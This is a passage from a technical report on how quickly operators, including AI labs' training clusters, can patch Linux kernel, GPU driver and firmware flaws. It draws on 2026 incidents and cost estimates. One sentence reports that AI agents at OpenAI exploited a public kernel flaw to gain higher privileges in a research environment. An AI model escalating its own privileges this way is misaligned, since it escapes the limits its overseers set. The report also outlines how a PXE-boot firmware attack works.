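Critics worry that mitigations take away the pressure to install the real fix. In the discussion of Levin's proposal, Brandon (2026), in *Re: [PATCH v3] killswitch*, argued that developers have to correct flaws properly, however long it takes, and shouldn't rely on switching code off. Levin intended the tool for the period before a fleet can reboot into a patched kernel, but on a training cluster that period could last for months. The longer the operator delays the reboot, the more mitigations it relies on, and a mitigation for one flaw may do nothing about the next. For example, unloading algif_aead would not have closed Fragnesia, a flaw in the kernel's network-encryption code that Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:24814* (2026) fixes.

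Cloudflare avoided this by working on the mitigation and the patch at the same time. It decided to send a corrected kernel through its automated reboot system before the policy was active across the fleet. The automated reboots resumed on 4 May, and staff manually rebooted servers that the system had already rebooted earlier that week. The rest followed the normal four-week cycle, so some servers may have depended on the policy alone for most of May.

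Together AI planned to test patched kernels on clusters outside production, checking speed, stability and compatibility with GPU drivers, and then roll them out region by region. It gave no completion date. It also planned to keep the module disabled after patching wherever nothing needed it. Disabling the module permanently adds protection beyond the patch and may block a later flaw in the same code.

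Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) recommends that operators who used the boot argument reboot into the corrected kernel and then remove the argument. During a training run, a lab could set a deadline for that reboot when it applies the mitigation, and count every node as unpatched until it runs the corrected kernel. Staff could qualify that kernel and install it on the nodes' disks while training continues, so that it is ready for the next planned stop.

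## How fast did real clusters patch in the emergencies of 2026?

When a serious Linux kernel flaw became public in April 2026, some operators restarted thousands of nodes within a day or two by killing every job on them. Operators that let jobs finish took up to a week and a half. Some cloud customers waited more than two weeks for a patched system image, which they then had to install themselves. Most of the published figures come from universities and national computing centres, which run many short jobs for many users.

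### Copy Fail and its successors

Researchers reported the April flaw, Copy Fail, to the Linux security team on 23 March, and developers added a fix to the main Linux code on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The researchers announced the flaw on 29 April, and working attack code was public within 24 hours.

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers have used. It gave government agencies until 15 May to apply mitigations, according to *Copy Fail* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The briefing described the reported attacks as limited.

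The fix had been public for four weeks by the time of the announcement, but many operators couldn't install it yet. Most clusters run a packaged version of Linux, such as Red Hat's or Ubuntu's, and each supplier has to build and test its own corrected kernel. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, told users of its cloud that no patched kernels were available yet for the systems it supported, and Red Hat released its first corrected kernel on 4 May. This contradicts a report by the news site CyberScoop that the major suppliers had released patches before the announcement.

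Patch latency therefore depends heavily on when the count starts. A cluster that had Red Hat's corrected kernel running everywhere on 5 May was patched 34 days after the first fix, six days after the announcement and one day after Red Hat's release. The one-day figure is the fairest measure of the operator's own speed. The 34-day figure is closer to the time a capable attacker could have had, since anyone could read the fix and work out what it corrected.

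More kernel flaws soon followed. Dirty Frag became public on 7 May, when the security company Tenable was still expecting patched kernels. Fragnesia, a variant that needed fixes beyond the Dirty Frag patches, appeared six days later, according to University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")* (2026). OSG, the research-computing consortium, sent its members four more kernel warnings between late June and the end of July. In the same period, the University of Tartu's computing centre closed its cluster because of a flaw in the XFS file system, according to UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident*.

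| Date of announcement or warning | Flaw | Part of the kernel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Copy Fail | Encryption interface | UCLA |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag | Network encryption | Tenable |
| 13 May | Fragnesia | Network encryption | University of Cologne |
| 26 June | DirtyClone | Handling of shared network packets | OSG |
| 6 July | CVE-2026-46242 | Event notification (epoll) | OSG |
| 8 July | GhostLock | Real-time locks | OSG |
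| About 22 July | Not named | XFS file system | UTHPC |
| 30 July | CVE-2026-53264 | Network scheduler | OSG |

These eight flaws arrived about 13 days apart on average. At that rate, a 60-day training run would meet four or five of them.

Fast patching may even have introduced one of the flaws. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes the researcher Hyunwoo Kim's argument that Fragnesia became exploitable only because of the Dirty Frag patch of 5 May, which would mean that it had existed for about nine days. Participants in the mailing-list discussion disagreed about which kernels had the flaw. If Kim is right, operators who installed the first patch promptly removed one flaw but introduced another. Ordinary qualification would probably not have caught the new flaw, because it checks for crashes and slowdowns, and the patched kernel worked normally.

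### Clusters that stopped every job

Georgia Tech shut down its Phoenix, Firebird and ICE clusters, which have nearly 2,000 compute nodes between them. At 1:31 p.m. on 30 April, it told users that all running jobs would stop at 3 p.m., according to Georgia Tech's *Remediation work for Linux vulnerability* (2026). Staff then rebuilt the nodes. ICE and Phoenix came back about 19 hours after the shutdown, and Firebird about two hours later.

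Leaving 2,000 nodes idle for 19 hours loses about 38,000 node-hours, more than four times the loss from the four-hour full stop in Google's maintenance guidance. Georgia Tech hasn't published a breakdown of the time. ICE and Phoenix reopened at around 10 the next morning, so part of the delay may have come from finished nodes waiting overnight for someone to check and release them.

Patching fewer machines was not always faster. The university's College of Computing began patching more than 1,000 other Linux systems, including teaching machines, infrastructure and research servers, at 8 p.m. the same day. Georgia Tech (2026) reported that staff had patched all the vulnerable systems then online by 4 p.m. on 2 May, 44 hours later, with a few awkward cases left for Monday. A cluster of similar nodes is probably easier to patch because staff can repeat one procedure.

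Penn State found on the morning of 30 April that its cluster was vulnerable, and rebooted it straight away. Penn State's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) explains that the faulty code was part of the kernel, so disabling it required a reboot, which killed every running job. The university doesn't say how long the work took.

In *Closing the AF_ALG Window*, MacDonald expected live patches for Red Hat-type kernels to arrive one to three weeks after the announcement, because the fix changed a data layout that several parts of the kernel share. KernelCare's patches were faster but still took three days, too slow for an operator who wanted to act within hours.

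In Norway, the national computing provider Sigma2 closed three supercomputers, Saga, Betzy and Olivia, at 11:30 a.m. on 30 April. It patched and rebooted them, and they were back in production at 7:42 p.m., about eight hours later, according to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026). The whole incident lasted just over three days because it also affected storage and web services.

The Italian centre CINECA stopped all jobs on its clusters and restarted every compute node. Three smaller systems were available again by about 10 p.m. on 30 April, according to CINECA's *Access to HPC clusters restored for Galileo100, Pitagora and EFGW* (2026). Leonardo, its largest machine, took longer. It has 3,456 GPU nodes and 1,536 CPU nodes (*LEONARDO*, 2023), which makes it the closest match here to a large training cluster.

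Leonardo's CPU nodes were back by the early hours of 1 May, but its GPU nodes weren't. CINECA's *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026) reported that the centre had also had to fix a problem with the subnet manager, the software that sets up routes through an InfiniBand network. The problem had stopped nodes from communicating. CINECA expected the GPU nodes to return by the next day, and an undated notice, *Leonardo Booster back in production*, later confirmed that they were back.

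CINECA doesn't say whether the mass restart caused the network trouble, but patched nodes can't resume a training run until the network works. An operator planning a full stop should allow time to restore the network as well as reboot the nodes.

### Clusters that kept jobs running

An attacker could use Copy Fail only after getting a program onto the machine. On a shared cluster, users connect through a few login nodes and submit jobs to a queue. Closing the login nodes keeps new attackers out while existing jobs continue, but it is a temporary mitigation because it doesn't stop a malicious program that is already running.

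LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, closed its login nodes at 7 a.m. on 30 April, patched them and reopened them three and a half hours later. Jobs on the compute nodes continued, according to LUMI's *Login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode*. The University of Innsbruck also closed its login nodes to deal with Dirty Frag on 8 May, which took a little over four hours. It lost no jobs, according to its *LEO & LCC3* (2026).

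EPFL, a Swiss university, patched its compute nodes without stopping any jobs. By 1 May it was returning patched nodes to service in stages. Jobs on unpatched nodes could finish, but their users couldn't log in to those nodes, according to EPFL's *Progressive Restoration of SCITAS Clusters* (2026). This reduced the risk on each node until staff could patch it.

LuxProvide closed Luxembourg's MeluXina supercomputer for about 13.5 hours overnight and into 30 April, and applied a mitigation that affected some running jobs. In *Access blocked due to high-level vulnerability* (2026), it promised to apply a permanent fix later, without stopping production, once the vendor had released patches and staff had qualified them. The University of Tartu also applied mitigations to all its services in April, which took about seven hours, according to UTHPC's *Possible temporary service interruptions due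 to Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026).

LUMI and Tartu both had more trouble in July. LUMI's operators closed logins on the afternoon of 6 July for security fixes, and a day later they still couldn't estimate when logins would reopen. The closure lasted about 64 hours. Jobs kept running for most of that time, but the operators then rebooted the compute nodes gradually and terminated some of the jobs still running.

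LUMI reopened on the morning of 9 July, and another critical kernel flaw became public that evening. This time the operators stopped new jobs from starting and let running jobs finish over the weekend, as LUMI's *Security maintenance on compute nodes* describes.

Tartu closed its Rocket cluster on the evening of 9 July to fix the epoll flaw and GhostLock. It reopened the login nodes the next morning, closed them again about two and a half hours later, and restored full service after 18 hours in total, according to UTHPC's *HPC cluster Rocket is temporarily unavailable due to ongoing security fixes* (2026). Tartu let jobs continue if they were already running when the closure began.

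The type of flaw probably explains much of the difference between April and July. Operators could switch off the encryption interface behind Copy Fail, but almost every server program uses epoll, so they usually have to install a corrected kernel to fix a flaw there.

### Weekends and rolling reboots

CSC, Finland's national computing centre, scheduled an 81-hour closure of its Puhti and Mahti clusters, from 9 a.m. on Friday 15 May to 6 p.m. on Monday 18 May. It rebooted all the compute nodes and warned that this might have interrupted some longer jobs. CSC's *Unscheduled service break on Mahti and Puhti* (2026) doesn't name the flaws, but the closure began two days after Fragnesia was announced. CSC said it was taking the time it needed to apply the mitigations properly.

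The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) took the slowest and least disruptive approach. On 11 June it began a rolling reboot of all its clusters to fix a flaw in nf_tables, the kernel's packet-filtering code. It rebooted the login nodes first, and rebooted each compute node without affecting running jobs. According to OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026), 29 nodes still needed a reboot on 17 June, and the work was complete on 22 June.

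Those last 29 nodes took five of the 11 days. OSC doesn't explain the delay, but long jobs probably caused it, since a rolling reboot that spares every job has to wait for the longest one to finish. OSC used the same reboots to install other operating-system updates and move two clusters to a different version of NVIDIA's kernel modules. This avoided a second interruption but meant changing several things at once during a security fix.

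### Cloud customers had to act for themselves

SageMaker HyperPod is an AWS service for long training jobs on large clusters. AWS said in *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) that HyperPod patches would be available by 15 May for Copy Fail (16 days after the flaw became public) and by 20 May for Dirty Frag (13 days after). CISA's deadline was also 15 May.

HyperPod customers then had to update their clusters themselves, although AWS planned to patch existing resources in its other SageMaker services. Short SageMaker training jobs received the corrected kernel automatically if they started after the patch dates. A HyperPod job running since April kept the flawed kernel until its owner stopped it.

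AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod AMI releases for Slurm* (2026) lists new system images on 7 May and 27 May, both with the same kernel version, but doesn't identify the flaws that either one fixes. The later image had a known fault in automatic recovery that could send a job back to the queue after a node failure instead of resuming it on the replacement node. A customer who updated for security could therefore have recovered more slowly from ordinary failures.

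In July, AWS added an option to patch nodes automatically as they become idle in HyperPod clusters managed with Kubernetes. This should help clusters that run many short jobs but do little for one long run.

Other clouds also left much of the work to customers. Microsoft's *Apply Copy Fail and DirtyFrag CVE mitigations at-scale* (2026) told users of its managed Kubernetes service to upgrade the system image on existing nodes or apply a mitigation. Nebius, a GPU cloud company, applied the mitigation on the training clusters it manages, but its *CVE-2026-31431* told other customers to recreate their machines from a new image or disable the faulty module.

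A wider test found that many GPU clouds are slow to patch even in normal times. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) examined 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. Only a handful tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. On one cluster, all the installed software was more than two years out of date. Monthly patching would have fallen behind quickly in 2026, when a new kernel emergency arrived about every two weeks.

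### Hours or weeks

The table compares the responses for which operators published enough detail. The times run from the start of the closure or rollout, except for AWS.

| Operator and month | Machines | Method | Effect on running jobs | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, April | Login nodes only | Closed and patched | None | 3.5 hours |
| University of Innsbruck, May | Two systems | Closed logins and applied mitigation | None | 4 hours |
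| UTHPC, April | All services | Applied mitigation | Possible interruptions | 7 hours |
| Sigma2, April | Three supercomputers | Patched and rebooted | Some possibly interrupted | 8 hours |
| LuxProvide, April | One supercomputer | Applied mitigation | Some affected | 13.5 hours |
| Georgia Tech, April | Nearly 2,000 compute nodes | Shut down and rebuilt | All stopped | 19 to 21 hours |
| Penn State, April | One cluster | Rebooted | All killed | Not published |
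| CINECA, April | Leonardo, 4,992 nodes | Restarted every node | All stopped | CPU nodes by early 1 May, GPU nodes later |
| LUMI, July | Whole system | Closed logins, then rebooted gradually | Some terminated | 64 hours, with reboots still under way |
| CSC, May | Two clusters | Closed and rebooted | Some possibly interrupted | 81 hours (planned) |
| OSC, June | All clusters | Rolling reboot | None | 11 days |
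| AWS, May | HyperPod training clusters | Customer installs update | Depends on customer | 16 days until a Copy Fail patch was due |

Most of OSC's 11 days resulted from its promise not to interrupt anyone's job, while the operators that restarted everything could work on many nodes at the same time. The number of nodes doesn't explain the differences in patching time, since Georgia Tech rebuilt nearly 2,000 nodes in less time than CSC set aside for two clusters.

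The amount of disruption also depends on the flaw. In April, one flaw forced CINECA to restart every node and stop every job. In July, it dealt with another flaw on all its clusters without any reboots, and running jobs continued, according to CINECA's *Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW back in production* (2026).

Even a planned stop can overrun. CINECA's *Leonardo Production Restoration Update*, an undated notice about an unnamed flaw, reported that complications had left too little time to patch all of Leonardo's compute nodes and that the centre expected to need another day.

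Cloud customers spent most of the delay waiting for a supplier. A HyperPod customer who could restart a cluster in an hour still had no AWS patch to install for about two weeks, although a mitigation might have been possible sooner. Operators that controlled their own kernels could act as soon as they knew how to disable the faulty code.

Some of the fastest times are for mitigations and shouldn't count as completed patches. LuxProvide still had to install the permanent fix, and Penn State said it rebooted to disable the exploit. Georgia Tech said it was shutting down to apply mitigations, although it later wrote of applying fixes. Where a corrected kernel still had to be installed, the patch latency was longer than the closure that users noticed.

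### How well do these cases match a training cluster?

Job length is the biggest difference. OSC could reboot every node in 11 days without stopping a job, which implies that no job kept its nodes for much longer than that. Neither OSC's policy nor LUMI's decision in July to let running jobs finish over a weekend would work during a two-month run.

A full stop may be easier for a lab, however, than it was for Georgia Tech, which had to interrupt many unrelated users, some with conference deadlines. Many of their jobs may not have saved any progress. A lab with one large run could save a checkpoint first, and the 90 minutes of warning that Georgia Tech gave would be more than enough.

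Universities also had more reason to hurry, because their clusters let thousands of people run programs on shared machines, which is the access that Copy Fail required. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' page, rates patching as high priority for shared systems and container clusters, but medium for servers used by a single team. A training cluster that only one lab can use may fall into the medium group, unless it also runs untrusted code.

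Nearly all these emergencies involved the kernel. The only driver work was OSC's change of NVIDIA modules, which it made in addition to a kernel fix. No operator describes an urgent firmware update across thousands of GPU nodes. Such an update could require power cycles and, on rack-scale systems, coordinated work on whole racks, so it would likely take longer than the times above.

No frontier AI lab or large GPU cloud appears to have published a comparable account of an emergency patch on its training clusters, with the number of nodes, the method and the time to completion. Together AI and Cloudflare come closest, but their fast responses were mitigations, not corrected kernels.

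Universities publish notices because they have to tell their users about closures, but a lab can tell its staff privately, so the lack of public accounts doesn't mean that labs patch slowly. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs usually rent whole physical machines and give the cloud company only read access to their systems, so the labs probably do most of this patching themselves. The only public evidence of how they do comes from the same article, which reports that AI agents at OpenAI used a recent, publicly known kernel flaw to gain higher privileges in its research environment in July, so at least some machines there lacked the fix.

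## How fast could a lab patch thousands of GPU nodes?

A lab with 2,000 GPU nodes could probably get a driver or kernel fix running on all of them six hours to three days after receiving it. A firmware fix would take four days to two and a half weeks. Testing takes up most of that time. The restart might take an hour or two if the lab can stop the whole run and patch every node at once.

These figures come from a simple sum:

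patch latency = qualification + (number of batches × time per batch) + repair

Qualification is the testing before the rollout. A lab patches all the nodes in one batch if it stops the whole cluster, or in many batches if it does a rolling update. Repair is the time spent fixing or replacing nodes that don't return to service. Vendors publish some of these times, but much of the rest is assumption.

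### How long does one node take?

The best published figures are for firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists update times for an eight-GPU DGX B300 server. The motherboard tray takes 1 hour 49 minutes if its components are updated one at a time, and the tray that carries the GPUs takes another 11 minutes. Updating the motherboard components in parallel takes 35 minutes, slightly longer than the 30 minutes that the slowest one, a programmable logic chip, needs by itself. The management controller takes 24 minutes and the BIOS takes 9.

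The times change between releases. Five months earlier, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gave 80 minutes for the same parallel update. For older servers, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* and *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* give identical motherboard times.

| Server and release | Motherboard tray, one component at a time | Motherboard tray, in parallel | GPU tray | Source |
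|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300, March 2026 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 20 min | 12 min | NVIDIA |
| DGX B300, August 2026 | 1 h 49 min | 35 min | 11 min | NVIDIA |
| DGX B200, July 2026 | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 9 min | 11 min | NVIDIA |
| DGX H100/H200, July 2026 | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 9 min | 11 min | NVIDIA |

For the B300, the one-at-a-time total is exactly the sum of the component times, so it doesn't include the power cycle that activates the new firmware, or booting and checking the node afterwards.

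A lab has to stop training to install this firmware, as well as for the power cycle, whereas it can copy a new kernel to its nodes' disks while training continues. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells operators to stop all GPU activity first, including the command that displays a GPU's status, because such activity can block the update. A heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable.

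A lab may need to install only part of the firmware package to get a security fix. The August release for the B300 had security fixes for the GPU tray but none for the BIOS or management controller. Installing the GPU-tray firmware alone would take 11 minutes, though the node might then have a combination of versions that the lab would need to test itself.

Such fixes are fairly frequent. NVIDIA's version numbers show B300 releases in March, May, July and August 2026, and the *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists fixes for vulnerabilities in the GPU-tray package from March. At least one new release would probably come out during a 60-day run.

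Rack-scale systems need more steps. For a GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) gives roughly this order:

1. Staff update the management controller on each compute tray, then cut and restore power to the tray.
2. They start the operating system, update the firmware of the processors and GPUs, and cycle the power again.
3. They update the network cards and reboot the tray.
4. On each NVLink switch tray, they update the management controller, the programmable logic, the BIOS and finally the switch's operating system, with a power cycle at the end.

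The first step took 13 minutes in NVIDIA's sample output. After the power cycle, the controller needs another two or three minutes to respond. A newer edition of the guide, which also covers GB300 racks, still requires a power cycle after each component.

NVIDIA's estimates for a switch tray add up to about 38 minutes before the power cycle. Its automation software allows up to 120 minutes for a switch firmware upgrade and ten more for the switch to come back, but most upgrades should be quicker.

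The published times total just under an hour, excluding the second compute-tray update, the network cards and all of the boots. Two to four hours for a whole rack is a reasonable assumption. A lab can update many racks at the same time.

Vendors publish less about drivers and kernels. AMD sets time limits for its driver tool, such as 60 minutes for a node to reboot, but gives no typical times. Unloading one driver and loading another should take minutes once the job has stopped. AMD's tool builds the driver for a node's kernel if no prebuilt copy exists, so an operator should build it before stopping the run.

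On GB200 racks, staff install the new system packages, including the driver, in a copy of the operating-system image and reboot the nodes into it. They can prepare the image days ahead, so the run stops only for the reboot and the checks. There are no published times, but 15 to 30 minutes for a driver reload and 30 to 60 minutes for a kernel reboot seem reasonable estimates, including short checks.

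Combined updates can still require more than one restart. In *Managed Rollout*, HPE's procedure for its Cray supercomputers, staff reboot the nodes into a new system image, update the network-card firmware, and then reboot the nodes again.

Checking nodes could take longer than updating them. NVIDIA sells software that benchmarks a node or rack and checks its processors, memory, storage, network and firmware versions. Reflection AI runs a load test for 2 to 2.5 hours after repairs. Adding a test that long to a kernel reboot would at least triple the total time.

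### Patching 2,000 nodes

Suppose a run uses 2,000 nodes, or 16,000 GPUs, and each node needs two hours. On the B300, if staff install the August firmware components in parallel, over an hour of that is left for the power cycle, boot and tests. Restarting the run takes ten minutes. Qualification and repair come later.

In a full stop, the lab patches all 2,000 nodes together and the run loses two hours, plus the restart.

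If the lab instead patches the nodes in 20 batches of 100, has no spares and can't run the job on fewer nodes, the run stays halted for all 20 batches and loses 40 hours.

With 100 spare nodes, staff can swap in patched nodes batch by batch, stopping the run only for the 20 swaps, which take ten minutes each. Moving the run entirely onto patched nodes still takes 40 hours. Staff then need another two hours to patch the last 100 nodes removed from the run, which completes the fleet.

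If the training software can drop a replica, a lab with eight replicas of 250 nodes each can patch them one at a time. This takes 16 hours, during which the run continues at seven-eighths of its normal speed. It therefore loses two hours of work, the same as stopping the whole run to patch every node at once. Each returning replica adds a short delay, about 100 seconds if it matches Meta's test on a much larger cluster.

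| Method | Time until the run uses only patched nodes | Training time lost | Node-hours lost, including spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 2 hours | 2 h 10 min | 4,300 |
| 20 batches, no spares | 40 hours | 40 h 10 min | 80,300 |
| 20 batches, 100 spares | 40 hours | 3 h 20 min | 10,700 |
| Eight replicas in turn | 16 hours | 2 h 13 min | 4,400 |

Every method takes each node out of service for two hours, which comes to 4,000 node-hours:

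- Full stop: 2,000 nodes × 2 hours = 4,000
- Replicas: 250 nodes × 16 hours = 4,000
- Spares: 100 nodes × 40 hours = 4,000

The 20 batches without spares lose 2,000 × 40 = 80,000 node-hours, of which 76,000 come from the 1,900 working nodes that wait while staff patch the other 100. Patching in batches is only worthwhile if the rest of the cluster can keep training.

The smaller differences come from restarts. With spares, the run pauses 20 times, and each pause leaves all 2,000 nodes idle for ten minutes, which adds about 6,700 node-hours in total. Swapping nodes during the run's ordinary stops could avoid some of this. Fourteen stops a day would be enough to keep up with the patching, but at three a day, waiting for 20 stops would take nearly a week.

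Borrowing more spares makes the rollout faster and wastes less compute. With 400, the lab needs five batches and finishes in ten hours. The spares still use 4,000 node-hours (400 × 10), but the run pauses five times instead of 20. The earlier formula for batch size gave batches of about 30 nodes, which would take 134 hours to get through this cluster, because it assumed that the lab keeps its spares in reserve all month. A lab that expects emergencies should therefore arrange in advance to borrow nodes from other work.

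The time per node matters much more in a rolling update than in a full stop. Cutting it from two hours to 45 minutes saves 75 minutes in a full stop, but 25 hours in a rolling update of 20 batches.

### Testing, failed nodes and bottlenecks

Qualification time can affect the total more than all these differences. With six hours of testing, the full stop finishes after 8 hours, while the 20 batches with spares take 46 hours, nearly six times as long. With three days of testing, the totals are 74 and 112 hours. A lab that always tests for days gains relatively little from a faster rollout.

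HPE recommends updating one "canary" node first and checking that it boots correctly before updating the others. Clusters with several kinds of node may need a canary for each. In the example, this step would add two hours. A canary catches faults that affect every node, but it would probably miss a fault that affects only 1% of them. Even a first batch of 100 nodes would miss such a fault 37% of the time.

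When a lab restarts 2,000 nodes, some will almost certainly fail to return. If each node has a 1% chance of failing, 20 will fail on average, and the chance that all of them return is about one in 500 million. A synchronous run that needs all 2,000 nodes can't restart if any are missing.

If two technicians work separately and each repair takes 30 minutes, repairing 20 failed nodes takes five hours. The other 1,980 nodes would lose about 9,900 node-hours waiting, more than twice the loss from patching. With about 30 patched spares, the run could restart at once in nearly 99% of cases. A full stop therefore needs spares too, though far fewer than a rolling update.

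Patching one replica at a time has the same problem on a smaller scale. All 250 nodes in a replica would come back only 8% of the time, so nearly every replica would need spare nodes or repairs before it could rejoin. The other seven replicas could keep training in the meantime.

The 1% rate is an assumption, and real failures aren't always independent. Meta's faulty network-card firmware prevented about 3% of cards from starting their servers. A notice about Dell servers, republished by BugZero, describes a fault that could affect every node. Because of a limitation in Dell's management controller, the remote power cycle recommended after a GPU firmware update could leave several components running the old version.

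Dell's workaround is to use a different remote command, but physically power cycling the node also works. Power cycling 2,000 nodes by hand, at five minutes each, would take 167 hours of labour. A canary would reveal the problem if someone checked which firmware version was running.

Shared equipment can also slow a full stop. In NVIDIA's example, the two main firmware packages for a GB200 compute tray total 178 megabytes. A server with a 10-gigabit connection could send them to 2,000 trays in about five minutes. If each node also had to download a 10-gigabyte operating-system image during the stop, the same server would need more than four hours to send the images. Ten servers would need 27 minutes, and copying the image to local disks beforehand would remove the wait.

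A data centre may also need to limit how many nodes start at once, to avoid overloading its power supply. If staff started 200 nodes every five minutes, the last of ten groups would start 45 minutes after the first. Operators should stagger only the step that causes the bottleneck, because putting the same groups through the whole two-hour process one after another would take 20 hours.

A small test may not reveal these limits, as Lablup found when 60 servers overloaded its storage system.

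### Estimates for drivers, kernels and firmware

The following time ranges are for 2,000 eight-GPU nodes, measured from when the lab receives a fix it can install. The range for the rolling update is based on having 100 spare nodes.

| | Driver | Kernel | Full firmware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | 6–48 hours | 6–48 hours | 4–14 days | Assumed for drivers and kernels; Vashishtha's and Meta's accounts for firmware |
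| Time per batch | 15–30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 1–3 hours | NVIDIA's installation times for firmware; the rest assumed |
| Repair | 0–5 hours | 0–5 hours | 0–24 hours | Assumed |
| Total, full stop | 6–54 hours | 7–54 hours | 4–15 days | Calculated |
| Total, 20 batches | 11–63 hours | 16–73 hours | 5–18 days | Calculated |

The lowest totals are possible only if the lab has images prepared, enough patched spares to replace every failed node, and staff ready to begin. The highest totals include time for slow testing and for repairs that the lab must finish before it can count every node as patched.

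Firmware updates on rack-scale systems would more realistically take two to four hours per batch. That adds an hour to a full stop and 20 hours to a rolling update. The extra time makes little difference to a total that already includes at least four days of testing.

The evidence for the firmware range is stronger for installation times, which come from NVIDIA, than for qualification times, which come from a fleet of custom accelerators and from Meta's network cards. A lab with an urgent fix for one component might test it for less than four days.

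In a real kernel emergency, Georgia Tech had almost no time to prepare and took 19 to 21 hours to patch nearly 2,000 nodes. The table estimates 30 to 60 minutes for the kernel batch. If a lab's stop also took 20 hours, the kernel range for a full stop would become 26 to 73 hours. A lab that has never rehearsed a full stop should plan for a time closer to Georgia Tech's.

### Waiting for the vendor

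A lab can speed up its own work, but it can't install firmware that its supplier hasn't released. A flaw that became public in October 2026 shows how long a lab may have to wait. It was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, in May with a code-review system built on Gemini models. A research model at Anthropic found it separately in early September, according to *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an article in The Hacker News. The affected package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

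The EDK II project merged a fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. The fix then had to pass through each hardware maker. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives the position at the start of December:

- HPE had fixed firmware for several server families, with builds dated 11 to 13 November.
- Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and many older boards got one only on request.
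- AMD referred customers to the maker of their hardware.

HPE's first builds with the fix came 27 to 29 days after the fix entered EDK II. If a lab received a build immediately and took 4 to 15 days to install it on all its nodes, it would finish 31 to 44 days after the fix entered EDK II.

Most hardware will probably take longer. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and ThreatRoundup gives the company's estimate for critical UEFI fixes as 6 to 12 months or more. If a supplier took six months to release the firmware, the lab's own 4 to 15 days would be at most 8% of the total. A lab could save more time by pressing its suppliers for dates than by speeding up its rollout.

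Updating the operating system doesn't fix this flaw on a physical server. Some Linux packages contain the same EDK II code, but they provide firmware for virtual machines. An inventory tool could therefore report a corrected package on a node whose motherboard firmware is still vulnerable.

### Protecting the restart

The EDK II flaw is in the code for PXE boot, which lets a machine load its operating system over the network. Operators often use PXE boot to install or reinstall many servers at once.

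While a machine is booting this way, an attacker who can reach it over the network needs no password to send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed area of memory. Any such attacker can crash the boot, and one who knows the exact firmware build can instead run code before the operating system starts. In Google's laboratory test, the machine then loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was still on.

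ThreatRoundup reports that attack code was public by early December, though nobody had reported a real attack. It also cites Red Hat's statement that machines already running, and those that boot from a local disk, aren't exposed this way. A node in the middle of a two-month run is therefore safe from this attack until someone restarts it.

Some AI clusters boot over the network at every restart. NVIDIA's *Initial Cluster Setup*, part of its instructions for large DGX clusters, tells staff to make the network each node's first boot option. If the nodes' firmware contains the flaw, stopping the whole cluster for a kernel patch exposes all 2,000 nodes when they restart. A successful attacker could take control of a node before its patched kernel loads.

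Clusters of identical servers may be easier targets, since an attacker who learns one node's firmware build probably knows it for the rest. Frequent patching also means more restarts. A lab that rebooted for every kernel emergency, at the 2026 rate of about one every 13 days, would network-boot its nodes around 14 times in the six months before a slow supplier released the firmware update.

The lab can greatly reduce this risk without the vendor's fix. The attacker has to reach the node while it boots, so the network that delivers operating-system images should be separate from the one that training jobs and users can reach. ThreatRoundup recommends filtering oversized error messages on that network. Blocking all messages of that type would interfere with how machines agree on packet sizes.

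The other option is to turn network boot off and boot from local disks. Staff would have to copy each new kernel to the nodes' disks before the stop, which would also avoid the download bottleneck. To reinstall a broken node over the network, they would have to turn network boot back on for that node.

This change needs testing too. NVIDIA's March release for the B300 fixed a fault in which boot-order changes made remotely through the management controller didn't take effect after a reboot. On servers with older firmware, staff could change the setting on every node, restart the cluster and find that it had still booted from the network. Restarting one node on an isolated network first is a safe way to check.

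## When is it worth stopping a training run for a patch?

It is usually worth stopping a large run to patch a flaw that attackers can reach and know how to exploit, because even a 20-hour stop does little harm compared with the theft or corruption of a frontier model. Few flaws meet both conditions. Most fixes can wait for the next regular stop, as long as the lab makes regular stops during the run.

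### Stop, mitigate or wait

The case for stopping at once, as Georgia Tech did in April, is that a lab can restart the run from a checkpoint at a roughly known cost, but it can't put an upper limit on the damage from a break-in, since it can't take back copied weights.

Mitigating a vulnerability while the run continues often protects the nodes sooner than stopping to patch would. It also gives the lab time to find problems in the patch, such as the firmware change that slowed the accelerators in Vashishtha's fleet by 5%. The main danger is that a temporary measure stays in place for months. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026) recommends recording the reason for any skipped reboot, the mitigation used instead and the date the exception expires.

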